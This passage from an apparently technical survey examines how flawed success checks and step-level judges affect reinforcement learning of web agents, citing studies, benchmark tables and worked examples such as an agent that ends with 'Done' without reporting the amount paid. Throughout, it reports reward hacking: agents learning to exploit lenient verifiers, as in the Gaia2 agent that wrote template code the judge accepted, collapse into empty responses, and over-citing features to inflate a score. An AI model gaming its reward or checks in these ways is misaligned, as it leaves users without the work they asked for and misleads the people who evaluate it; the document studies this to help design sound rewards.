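The first term is the same for every run, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The remaining signal is proportional to *J* = 1 − *FP* − *FN*, which is 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge and 0.67 for the Universal Verifier in-house. If *J* is positive, training should move in the right direction, but more slowly. If *J* is zero the agent learns nothing, and if it is negative the agent learns to fail. By this reasoning, even the judge that is right about only 42% of the runs it marks as successes would be usable, provided that its errors are random.

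### Random errors and errors the agent can cause

Errors in a success check are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends at most on whether the run succeeded, and systematic if it also depends on something in the task or the agent's behaviour. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and points out that an agent can learn to trigger systematic errors, so their rate rises during training, while the rate of random errors stays constant.

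The address rule's errors are systematic. Suppose that of 100 early runs at the order question, 10 succeed, 72 get lost and 18 reach the order page without giving the right amount. The rule passes 28 runs, the 10 successes and the 18 that reach the page without the right amount. Its false positive rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%, and it rejects no successes. Its *J* is therefore 0.80, which makes it look better than the Universal Verifier.

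Suppose training teaches the agent to reach the page every time, and the mix of good and bad endings stays the same. The rule passes all 100 runs, but only about 36 are real successes. Its false positive rate is now 100% and *J* is 0. The measured success rate has risen from 28% to 100%, while the true rate has risen from 10% to about 36%, where it stays. Because the agent has improved, a quick look at its behaviour might seem to confirm the training curve.

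Egashira and colleagues observed this pattern on arithmetic. They trained a 1.7B and a 7B model on long sums with decimals, using a close relative of GRPO. They could check every answer exactly, so they deliberately added errors to the reward and tracked both the faulty reward and the true one. Their results differed by type of error:

| Error added to the check | Result |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Slower learning, similar final performance |
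| Rejects right answers written in a certain format | Slower learning, because the model first has to abandon the format |
| Accepts answers that are close to the right one | True performance stalls |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | True performance stalls |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | True performance collapses |

When the check accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and almost every response then earned full reward. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, 85.6% of answers were correct with a clean check, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The two keywords had such different effects because a model that opened with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while one that had to mention "python" began writing code and inventing its output.

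On this evidence, an undiscounted address rule should cause a stall, because reaching the page doesn't interfere with reporting the amount. A discounted rule is closer to the "python" case, because the highest reward goes to runs that skip a step the user needs. This is an analogy, and an agent on real websites may behave differently.

Egashira and colleagues also found that a check's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the result. A check with very few false positives at first could still cause a collapse. In one comparison, the check with the higher error rate did less damage because its errors fell evenly on both sides of the right answer.

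### How easily the agent finds the error

Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a check errs than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it. Models can tolerate a lot of random error. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems when trainers flipped the reward on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though *J* was still positive.

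Some systematic errors also turn out to be harmless. Incomplete tests for programming tasks raised a model's training reward by 8.37 points and its real accuracy by only 0.20. But the false positives didn't increase over 800 steps, so the model evidently wasn't learning to write programs that exploited gaps in the tests.

Stopping, as in run B, requires no such discovery because every web agent already has a stop action. The closest case in Gupta and Joshi's review is from mathematics, where five of ten training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed. Within about 170 steps, the models had mostly settled into submitting empty responses. Like answering "Done" to "How much did I pay?", an empty response to a mathematics problem doesn't answer the question.

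Researchers disagree about whether false negatives are safer than false positives. In one comparison at the same *J* of 0.3, a code-writing model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with a clean check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on school mathematics in which random false negatives did more damage. Models can often adapt to systematic false negatives. When Egashira and colleagues rejected correct answers in English, models learned to answer in Chinese. Similarly, a web agent could learn to give a bare name if the check rejects full sentences, which would make little difference to the user.

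### The same mistake on many tasks

An address rule usually covers many tasks, and "Done" passes on all of them if the agent stops on the right page. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that this repetition matters. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a check that accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer per problem. In one version, each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in another, all 64 shared the same one. The check's false positive rate was the same in both versions.

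At the start, an average of 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, this fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but was 16.0% when all the problems shared one. Accuracy was 97.4% with separate wrong answers and 84.0% with a shared one. The 16.0% is too uncertain to distinguish from the starting level, but at a higher learning rate the shared wrong answer spread in all ten repetitions. When Li and colleagues gave each problem a separate copy of the model, sharing the wrong answer made no difference.

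They attribute this to the problems updating the same parameters. Training on a problem whose check accepts a response makes that response more likely on every problem, and training on one whose check rejects it makes it less likely. In a simplified version of their analysis, training favours the response if the share of problems whose checks accept it is higher than the model's current pass rate.

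Applying this loosely to a web agent, training would push the agent towards "Done" in general if 40% of the training tasks accept "Done" and the agent passes 20% of its runs. The push would reverse once the pass rate exceeded 40%. The 40% would include genuine navigation tasks, for which "Done" is a good ending, so even correct rules could contribute to the habit. Run C's "$14.90" is different because no other task accepts that figure as the answer to its own question, although carelessness in reading a page might still spread.

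A web agent can read the request and learn to treat some questions differently from others, and Li and colleagues' models violate some of the assumptions behind the threshold. The experiment still gives a reason to repair shared mistakes first, because two corrections to the check that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart.

### A weak judge on live websites

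Yang and colleagues tested how judge quality affects a web agent by training the same 4B agent with three judges: GPT-4.1 (the default), Qwen3-VL-8B with no special training, and the 8B judge they had trained on GPT-4.1's labels. Each judge received the request, the agent's final answer, recent screenshots and the action history.

With the untrained 8B judge, the agent earned a higher training reward than with GPT-4.1, but its measured success on Online-Mind2Web was much lower. Yang and colleagues describe this as clear reward hacking. With the trained 8B judge, reward and success closely followed the GPT-4.1 run. The final scores of the agents were:

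| Judge during training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Trained 8B judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

The averages are almost identical, but the agent trained with the smaller judge was about five points worse on WebVoyager and about five points better on DeepShop. The agents may have learned slightly different habits from the two judges, or the differences may be noise from single training runs.

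This is the best available evidence that a faulty success label can mislead a web agent in training, and it qualifies Gupta and Joshi's statement that such studies don't exist. It doesn't test the final-page error, because the weak judge could read the agent's answer. The training curves also don't show how the agent got the weak judge to label its work a success. Judge size can't explain the result, because two judges of the same size had opposite effects.

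Training reward can also diverge from real success for reasons unrelated to the judge. Yang and colleagues normally used each batch of runs for two rounds of updates. When they used three, the training reward stayed high, but success on the benchmark peaked early and then fell. They attribute the decline to reusing old runs, which the agent had produced before its behaviour changed.

### An agent that exploited its verifier

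In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) caught an agent exploiting a judge in a simulated phone with apps such as email, contacts and calendars. Their verifier compares each action that changes something with one that a person specified in advance. It requires exact matches for items such as email identifiers and uses a language model to compare free text.

In the search tasks, which correspond to information-seeking tasks on the web, the only such action is the agent's final message to the user, so the reward depended largely on the language model judge's verdict on that message. When Froger and colleagues used the verifier to train an agent, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code in the message, and the judge wrongly accepted it. In one task, the agent had to name the contact with whom the user had the most events, but its message announced the result and then gave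 template code instead of the name.

The user was no better off than in run B, although this time the judge had read the answer. Froger and colleagues added a general check on message style, which stopped the exploit in later training. Their verifier had a precision of 0.99 on 450 hand-labelled runs, compared with 0.53 for a language model alone. A fixed test set like this is unlikely to include messages that an agent would write only after being rewarded for them.

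### Training against a known true reward

On the web, nobody can compute the true reward for every run, so researchers usually infer reward hacking from a separate evaluation. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task where they could compute the true reward. A software policy decides whether to allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the type of tool. A 4B model had to state the decision and cite the features responsible. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered.

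They trained the model for 150 steps against several deliberately flawed verifiers and also scored every response with an exact verifier. The model's true score started at 0.731. Training on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

One flawed verifier checked only whether the decision was right. The model already got almost every decision right, so the reward reached its maximum almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no signal. The true score ended at 0.714. The address rule would cause the same loss of signal once the agent always finds the page.

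Another verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never lowered that score, so the model began citing too many, in one case eight when three were enough. On held-out cases, the verifier's reward was 0.940 while the true score had fallen to 0.667. A web agent could exploit a must-include rule in the same way by listing every order total in the account.

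Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each verifier ranks a worse response above a better one, counting a tie as half an error. The decision-only verifier had an error rate of 0.504, no better than chance. On the four runs, with A as the only success, the address rule has an error rate of 1/3 because it ties A with B and C and correctly ranks A above D. With the 0.95 discount, it ranks B above A, and its error rate rises to 1/2.

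For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored responses too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. In a second set of experiments with different software and models, the ratio was 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The verifier that the model had exploited by over-citing caused some harm in all ten repetitions, but the harm was much smaller than in the original experiment and statistically clear in only seven.

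More capable models may be more vulnerable. A model that began the repeated experiment with a true score of 0.672 showed no clear damage. When the researchers gave it more initial training, so that it started at 0.764, training against the same verifier damaged it. Training against another imperfect verifier, a language model that ranked responses nearly correctly, did no harm and ended at 0.865, level with the exact reward.

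### Stronger judges with incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong judge that scored written answers to medical and science questions against a rubric. Three frontier models that played no part in the training scored the same answers. At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria for which the agent had just begun to receive credit and counted those that all three outside models rejected.

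With the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, the share of new criteria that were wrongly credited rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge's reward kept rising after the outside models' scores levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects and did not trend upward. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

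The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, and the weak one made about seven times as many. In 17.9% of the cases, the judge credited a claim that the answer never made, because it could infer the claim from the context. A judge that passes run B because the total is visible on the page makes a very similar mistake.

The stronger judge didn't guarantee better answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when frontier models compared answers without a rubric, they chose the untrained model's on 78.4% of the prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. Similarly, if the rubric for the order question gives no points for reporting the amount, even a perfectly accurate judge will give run B full marks.

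## Scoring each step with a trained model

A step-level model trained on outcome labels also learns the mistakes of the success check that produced them. Labels for single actions can instead come from people completing tasks by hand. Each click shows a good next move on that page, and a model can learn to score such moves above the alternatives. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) used this approach to build *Web-Shepherd*, which they describe as the first process reward model for web agents.

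### Learning from a person's next action

Annotators wrote requests for 50 websites and carried them out while a tool recorded every action. After review, the collection had 851 tasks and 9,473 expert actions. Kim and colleagues then had several language models propose actions at the same points and kept up to five per point that differed from the expert's, which gave 30,960 rejected actions. Matching each rejected action with the expert's gives about 31,000 preference pairs. Kim and colleagues describe the data as 40,000 pairs, but that is the total number of expert and rejected actions.

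An action that differs from the expert's isn't always wrong. An expert may click a search box before typing in it, while a model types straight away. Kim and colleagues wrote rules to drop such cases. If the expert scrolled, any other type of action counts as wrong. If the expert sent the user a message, GPT-4o judges whether the model's message was also correct.

The rules still leave many valid actions labelled as rejected. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) reports a manual audit of 100 rejected actions from the data behind WebArbiter, a later model trained on the same collection, in which 30 were valid alternatives. The rate was 12 in 100 in the data set that the paper proposes. A model trained on such labels learns to give low scores to good routes that the expert happened not to take, such as finding the order through the shop's search box.

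### From a checklist to a number

Web-Shepherd first turns the request into a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five. Kim and colleagues trained it to do this on checklists that GPT-4o wrote, at first from the requests and the experts' actions, and later from requests alone.

The model then receives the checklist, the current page, the history and the agent's proposed action with its reasoning. It writes a short assessment and gives each item a verdict of "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". With *L* items, the score is

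*r* = (1/*L*) Σ<sub>*l*</sub> [*P*<sub>*l*</sub>(Yes) + 0.5 × *P*<sub>*l*</sub>(In Progress)],

where *P*<sub>*l*</sub> is the probability that the model gives to that verdict on item *l*. A confident "Yes" is worth 1 and a confident "In Progress" is worth 0.5. Kim and colleagues average the result over five samples.

When the 8B model gave one plain verdict per item, it ranked the expert's action first at every step in only 14.8% of tasks. With probabilities and five samples, it did so in 63.7%. Plain verdicts probably produce many ties, because two different clicks can both leave an item "In Progress".

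The model scores an action before the browser carries it out, so it has to predict what the action will do.

### How often it picks the expert's action

Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench to test such models. It has 776 steps from 220 tasks. At each step, a model must pick the expert's action over four rejected ones, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The table shows how often each model ranked the expert's action first when given the page's text and a checklist supplied with the task.

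| Model | Mind2Web, new tasks | Mind2Web, new websites | Mind2Web, new domains | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.1% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.5% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 80.3% | 79.7% | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 85.9% | 95.7% |

Web-Shepherd leads GPT-4o by about 30 points or more in every column. However, the WebArena column covers only 69 steps, and its published percentages are consistent with 20 tasks. On the stricter measure of getting every step of a task right, the 8B model scored 85% on WebArena and GPT-4o scored 15%, which would be 17 and 3 of the 20 tasks.

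The test also somewhat favours Web-Shepherd. Kim and colleagues filtered the test's rejected actions with the same rules they had used for the training data, though they added a manual check. GPT-4o had no chance to learn from that data which actions the rules treat as wrong.

### Guiding an agent as it works

Kim and colleagues next used the scoring model to choose an agent's actions on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, without training the agent. At each step they sampled 20 outputs from the agent and kept the five most frequent actions. The scoring model rated all five, and the browser carried out the highest-scoring one.

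| Model that scores the candidates | GPT-4o-mini as the agent | GPT-4o as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 23.64% | 31.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.24% | 26.67% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.12% | 36.97% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.55% | 39.39% |

The paper's results table shows a gain of 10.9 points over no search and 10.3 points over a prompted GPT-4o-mini judge with a checklist. The abstract instead gives 10.9 points as the gain over the judge. Without a checklist, the judge lowered success to 15.75%.

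The number of tasks completed rose from 39 with no search to 57 with the 8B model. The gain is a little over twice its standard error, treating the two as independent samples, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Kim and colleagues estimate that the 3B model costs $4.67 per 1,000 uses, compared with $43.57 for GPT-4o-mini and $435.74 for GPT-4o.

WebArena's own rules decided which runs counted as successes, so runs like B could count in Web-Shepherd's favour.

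### A score of 0.875 for run B

For "How much did I pay for my most recent order?", a reasonable checklist would have four items:

1. Open the account page.
2. Open the order history.
3. Open the latest order.
4. Report the amount paid.

Run B completes the first three. When the agent stops with "Done" on the order's page, a lenient model could mark the fourth "In Progress" because the agent has come close to the amount. The score would then be (3 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875, although the user gets nothing. If a strict model marked it "No", the score would still be 0.75. Run A scores 1, so an agent gets between 75% and 87.5% of the available score for finding the page. In run D, the user gets the correct amount, but the score is at most 0.25.

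The problem appears even earlier if the score guides a search. Suppose the agent is on the latest order's page and its candidate actions include scrolling down and stopping with "Done". Scrolling completes no new item, so it also gets "In Progress" on the fourth and scores 0.875, the same as stopping. Kim and colleagues broke ties by taking the action that the agent had sampled more often, which here would favor whatever the agent already tends to do. Exact ties are rare when scores are based on probabilities, but the right action still would not reliably score higher.

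Their error analysis includes this case. One of the three most frequent mistakes was misjudging what an action would lead to, such as giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the information the agent needed.

The instructions for writing the checklist can make this problem worse. For the general-purpose models in their comparison, Kim and colleagues defined a subgoal as an interaction that changes the page noticeably or changes the system's state, and told the models to leave out minor steps such as scrolling. Reporting an amount to the user does neither. A model that followed these instructions literally could list only the first three items, and run B would then score 1. Web-Shepherd's own prompt is looser and asks only for key milestones.

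Web-Shepherd also generates checklist items for site features that don't exist. Some of its checklists assumed filters on sites that had none, and one directed the agent to a missing customer reviews section. An agent can't complete such an item, so correct actions lose credit, and searching for the missing feature can earn some. The phantom criteria that Rosset and colleagues found in rubrics for whole runs have a similar effect.

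A designer can fix the example by making delivery of the answer a requirement instead of one item among four, so that a stop action scores 0 unless the answer item is a clear "Yes". *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a less strict method to judge whole runs. A model adds at most two task-specific cues to a general rubric, and the model's instructions mention partial-completion traps where the agent "might stop one step early". The judge also receives the agent's submitted answer.

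### Comparing two actions and giving reasons

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that checklists often pass actions that are only superficially correct. In one example, the agent must find the merge request behind a broken link, see whether its author has replied, and post an answer. One candidate action opens an unrelated merge request, and Web-Shepherd marks two of five items "Yes", for opening a merge request and for reviewing its content. The other starts a search for the right merge request and gets "No" on every item. By the formula, the wrong action scores about 0.4 and the sensible one about 0.

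In another case the checklist requires a particular route. The task is to create a project milestone, and an item says to look for the option under "Project information". Clicking there earns "In Progress", while clicking "Issues", which leads straight to milestones, earns "No". Zhang and colleagues chose these cases to make their point, and they don't measure how common such errors are.

WebArbiter compares two candidate actions for the same page, each with the agent's reasoning. It summarises the page, writes weighted criteria for that decision instead of using a checklist, and then picks the better action.

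Zhang and colleagues trained the judge in two stages on Kim and colleagues' pairs. They first had OpenAI's o3 write out reasoned comparisons for 10,000 pairs and trained a small model to reproduce them, a technique called distillation. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the remaining pairs to improve the judge rather than the web agent, with a reward of +1 if the judge's final verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

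The written reasons made the judge better on unfamiliar sites. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the first stage and the criteria, reinforcement learning raised the score on Mind2Web, the source of the training sites, from 39.18% to 86.00%, but lowered the score on WebArena from 42.79% to 35.80%. The model had apparently learned patterns that worked only on data like its training data.

### WebPRMBench

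Zhang and colleagues also built a larger test, WebPRMBench, with 1,150 steps from four sources. As in WebRewardBench, each step has one correct action and four rejected ones. The table shows how often each model ranked the correct action above all four.

| Model | Mind2Web (707 steps) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.69% | 43.88% | 30.00% | 25.53% | 43.28% |
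| GPT-4o | 52.62% | 66.67% | 66.67% | 55.19% | 60.29% |
| GPT-5 | 62.39% | 71.64% | 63.33% | 64.62% | 65.50% |
| WebArbiter 7B | 89.53% | 68.66% | 70.00% | 70.19% | 74.60% |

WebArbiter averages 9.1 points more than GPT-5, but most of that lead comes from Mind2Web. Over the other three sources, WebArbiter averages 69.6% and GPT-5 averages 66.5%. GPT-5 scores higher on WebArena.

Web-Shepherd's very different scores on the two tests give reason for caution about both. It ranked the expert's action first on 95.7% of WebArena steps in Kim and colleagues' test but on 43.88% in this one, where it scored below GPT-4o. This test has three times as many WebArena steps and draws its wrong actions from more models. Kim and colleagues' figure also came from a run with a reference checklist, though Web-Shepherd did nearly as well with its own. Neither the change in test data nor the checklist seems enough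 on its own to explain a drop of about 50 points.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the WebArena-Lite search with WebArbiter choosing among five candidates in a knockout tournament. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, success averaged 40.52% across the five sites, compared with 34.34% for Web-Shepherd. With GPT-4o, the averages were 47.01% and 40.65%. The full paper reports a largest lead of 6.4 points, while the conference abstract reports 7.2.

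WebArbiter and Web-Shepherd appear to have been tested on different numbers of tasks. Zhang and colleagues copied Web-Shepherd's results from Kim and colleagues, whose site-by-site percentages fit 165 tasks, while WebArbiter's fit a version with 155. If so, GPT-4o-mini completed 63 of 155 tasks (40.6%) with WebArbiter's guidance and 57 of 165 (34.5%) with Web-Shepherd's. If all ten of the missing tasks were failures with Web-Shepherd, its rate on the smaller set would be 36.8%. A gap of four to six points on so few tasks is within the range of chance.

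WebArbiter also has weaknesses that matter for run B. In one failure, it preferred an action that pointed to the wrong element on the page because the agent's reasoning matched the request well. If an agent justified stopping by writing that the order page shows the amount paid, WebArbiter might accept that too. In another failure, it preferred hovering on a to-do link to clicking it because hovering seemed safer, although hovering did nothing.

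Pairwise comparison also can't detect when every candidate is bad. If all five actions on the order's page are versions of "Done", one of them still wins the tournament.

### Step scores as a training reward

Both models were tested only for guiding an agent's search during a task. Kim and colleagues left their use in reinforcement learning to future work because of the cost, and Zhang and colleagues call it an open direction. The search tests don't show how well either model would train an agent, since training gives the agent thousands of chances to find a flaw in the scores.

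*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on step scores, but the scores come from a general model with a prompt. The agent first works on live websites, and every page it reaches is stored. For each stored page, the agent proposes several actions, which are not carried out. The model scores each action 1 or 0, based on the request, the history and a screenshot with the action's target marked. GRPO then compares the actions proposed for the same page, so no action is penalized for a later mistake.

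The main comparison was with a rule that gives credit for matching the action taken in a successful run. The table shows success rates for a 4B agent, with GPT-5 judging the runs.

| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Imitating its own successful runs | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Reward for matching a successful run | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
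| Reward from the step judge | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

The step judge did better on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the third. Its advantage came more from extra data than from better verdicts. When He, Yang and colleagues restricted the judge to pages from successful runs, as the matching rule requires, success on WebVoyager was 36.6% or 36.8%, depending on the judge, compared with 34.7% for the rule. The remaining gain of nearly six points presumably came from pages in failed runs. The table has no baseline that trains GRPO on the final outcome, so it doesn't show whether step scores beat an outcome reward.

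He, Yang and colleagues argue that a poor judge does less harm in training than in search, because one wrong verdict during search sends the agent to the wrong page, whereas errors on many pages can average out during training. They support this by comparing a 4B judge, which approved more than 70% of actions, with GPT-5-mini, which approved about half. Agents trained with the two judges were almost equally good.

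That evidence covers only differences in strictness, which GRPO cancels out, not systematic errors that an agent can learn to exploit. Yang and colleagues' untrained 8B judge of whole runs did mislead their agent. Judging single actions may be easier, or ten rounds of training may have been too few for the agent to find the judge's weak points.

The last step of Run B tests this set-up. He, Yang and colleagues keep pages only from runs in which the agent finished and gave an answer, right or wrong, so a run that ends with "Done" qualifies. The judge's instructions list bad targets, unfounded assumptions, wasted steps and lack of progress as faults, but don't mention incomplete answers. They also tell the judge to reject an action if a strictly better one exists, and on the order's page scrolling is better than stopping, so a careful judge would reject "Done". But the instructions also warn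 against useless scrolling, and the screenshot doesn't show that the total is further down.

A variant that takes less compute uses step scores only as penalties. *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a judge's score for the whole run with a small decision tree for each action. The tree penalises an action that fails to execute or leaves the page unchanged, and uses a model to assess progress only in doubtful cases. An action that changes the address is not penalised, wherever it leads, so only the final judge assesses whether the agent did the task. The trained model solved 38.1% of WebArena tasks when allowed five attempts. With separate modules for planning, locating elements, reflection and summary, the system reached 71.6%, but no experiment isolates the effect of the step penalties.

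### Actions that cannot be undone

Kim and colleagues argue that web agents need step scores because actions such as bookings can be irreversible. An outcome reward model can choose the best of eight solutions to a mathematics problem, but an agent that makes eight attempts to buy a plane ticket may end up with eight tickets and no refund, so something has to evaluate the purchase before it happens. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about submitting a wrong form.

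This argument applies to deployed agents. In training on a self-hosted site, an outcome reward is usable because the trainer can let the agent book eight flights and then restore the database. Training on live websites is still risky with step scores. He, Yang and colleagues never carry out the candidate actions they score, but they still have to send the agent to real sites to collect pages.

Even at work, the argument applies only to tasks that change something. An agent could attempt the order question eight times without harm, and an outcome judge could choose among the answers.

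An agent needs a decision before each irreversible action, which is much less than a score for every click. *WebGuard* (2025) grades actions by the seriousness of their effects. Adding an item to a cart is low, while deleting an account or sending an email is high and calls for human oversight. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how they could be reversed and by default requires confirmation for the upper three. Neither method needs an estimate of progress, but both rely on the user to notice when, for example, the agent proposes a flight on the wrong date. A good step score would still help the agent choose which flight to propose.

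A progress score can also reward mistakes. With an item such as "complete the booking", buying a ticket for the wrong day looks like a finished subgoal, much as opening the wrong merge request did.

In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) tested a search that combines step scores with caution about destructive actions, meaning those that change saved data. Simple rules flag a click beforehand if it might be destructive, and the program inspects the browser's traffic afterwards to see whether it was. Only about 37% of the flagged actions were destructive. The table shows results on 155 WebArena-Lite tasks as the team added parts to a GPT-4o agent.

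| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Several candidate actions per step, no backtracking | 54.84% |
| With basic tree search | 51.61% |
| With handling of destructive actions and saved checkpoints | 51.61% |
| With a rule that puts off risky actions | 58.71% |
| With backtracking rehearsed in a separate tab | 60.00% |

Handling destructive actions did not change the overall success rate. Delaying risky actions gained 11 tasks, but the rule delays stopping as well as destructive clicks, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Success rates also omit any damage that the check doesn't inspect.

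The delay on stopping matters for run B. Early termination is among the remaining risks that Dihan and colleagues list for their system, since a wrong stop ends the search. The agent cannot undo a stop, even though stopping changes nothing on the site, and a filter that looks for purchases and deletions would not block "Done".

### Whether demonstrations carry the final-page error

Labels taken from a person's demonstration don't depend directly on the final page. If the expert scrolled down the order's page to the total, then choosing "Done" there instead is a rejected action under Kim and colleagues' rules. The model learns to score "Done" below the scroll, which a rule based on the page's address can't teach.

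The protection depends on the demonstration being complete. An annotator who opens the order and reads the total on the screen may stop there, thinking the task is done, and "done" would then be the expert's action. Kim and colleagues asked each annotator to write a success check in WebArena's format and confirmed by program that the check passed the annotator's own run. They don't describe testing whether the check would fail an incomplete run. Reviewers went through every run by hand and discarded 15% of the data, which should have caught many incomplete runs.

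Answers are also rare in this kind of data. Kim and colleagues' collection has about 11 expert actions per task, and at most one or so is the final answer. In WebPRMBench, 94.4% of the correct actions are clicks, form entries and menu selections, and another 1.7% are scrolls, so only 45 of 1,150 could be answers. A model could score close to 96% without ever recognising a missing answer.

Automatic selection of reference runs removes the protection altogether. The matching rule that He, Yang and colleagues used as a baseline takes its reference actions from runs that passed an outcome check. If run B passes the check, "Done" becomes the correct action on the order's page, and the rule gives almost no reward to an agent that scrolls there.

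WebPRMBench lies between the two. Its correct actions come from runs that experts had labelled successful for AgentRewardBench. Rosset and colleagues disputed those labels in eight of 30 cases. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs that completed the task in the fewest steps, and had annotators remove detours. A run that skips the final answer is shorter than one that gives it, so that selection would have favoured any run like B among the labelled successes, unless an annotator noticed that the user never got the amount.

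## Rewarding milestones and sharing out the final result

Developers can reward individual steps without training a model to judge actions. They can reward the agent for reaching a milestone, an intermediate condition that a program or a general-purpose model can check, such as having the correct order open. They can also collect several runs of the same task and work out which actions separated the successes from the failures.

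### A bonus for opening the right page

The simplest milestone reward is a fixed bonus. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 0.5 when the agent opens the latest order's page, and 1 at the end if a correct success check passes. Run A gets 1.5 and run B gets 0.5, so the runs are still ranked correctly.

The bonus can do damage when the agent is weak and each action has a cost, which trainers often add to keep runs short. Suppose each action costs 0.1 and the agent reads the total on the order's page correctly only 5% of the time. It could instead look for a receipt in the shop's message inbox, where it gets the amount right 55% of the time. The average rewards would be:

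| Strategy | Actions | No bonus | Bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Opens the order and stops, as in run B | 4 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Opens the order, scrolls and answers | 5 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| Finds the receipt and answers | 5 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The bonus changes the agent's best strategy from looking for the receipt to copying run B. It makes the trip to the order worthwhile, but once the order is open, the agent already has the 0.5, so the bonus doesn't affect whether it should stop or answer. The step cost makes stopping better than answering with a 5% chance of success.

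With GRPO, the problem can arise without a step cost. Suppose a group has two runs like B and two that get lost. The bonus gives each B run an advantage of +1 and each lost run −1. An outcome reward would give all four zero, so the bonus provides the only signal. But it reinforces "Done" as strongly as the three correct clicks before it.

Giving the bonus on every visit is even worse, because the agent can open the order, go back and open it again, earning 0.5 for every two actions. With a limit of 15 actions, it could open the page seven times and earn 3.5, compared with 1.5 for run A.

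*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language-model agents, avoids this in its progress measure. It defines progress as the highest share of hand-labelled subgoals matched so far, so a second visit adds nothing. But an agent that puts a product in the cart and then removes it keeps its score. As a training reward, the measure would also leave run B with full credit for finding the page.

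### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which strategy is best. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

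where γ is the discount per action.

The extra rewards cancel when we add them up. Over a run of three actions, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(*s*<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>)] + γ[γΦ(*s*<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>1</sub>)] + γ<sup>2</sup>[γΦ(*s*<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>2</sub>)] = γ<sup>3</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>).

The potentials of the states in between cancel out, because the agent gains each one on arrival and loses it on the next move. Every run at a task starts from the same state, and so with the same Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>). If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping changes every run's total by the same amount and preserves the ranking of strategies.

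For the order question, let the potential be 0.5 while the agent is on the latest order's page and 0 everywhere else, including after the run ends. With no discount (γ = 1), no step cost and a correct success check, the rewards are:

| Action | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| First two clicks | 0 | 0 |
| Opens the latest order | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Scrolls to the total | 0 | no scroll |
| Ends the run | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
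| Total | 1 | 0 |

Both agents get credit for the third click as soon as they make it. Run B loses that credit when it stops without an answer, so its total is 0, the same as without shaping. In the earlier receipt example, this kind of bonus would reproduce the "no bonus" column.

### Conditions for the guarantee

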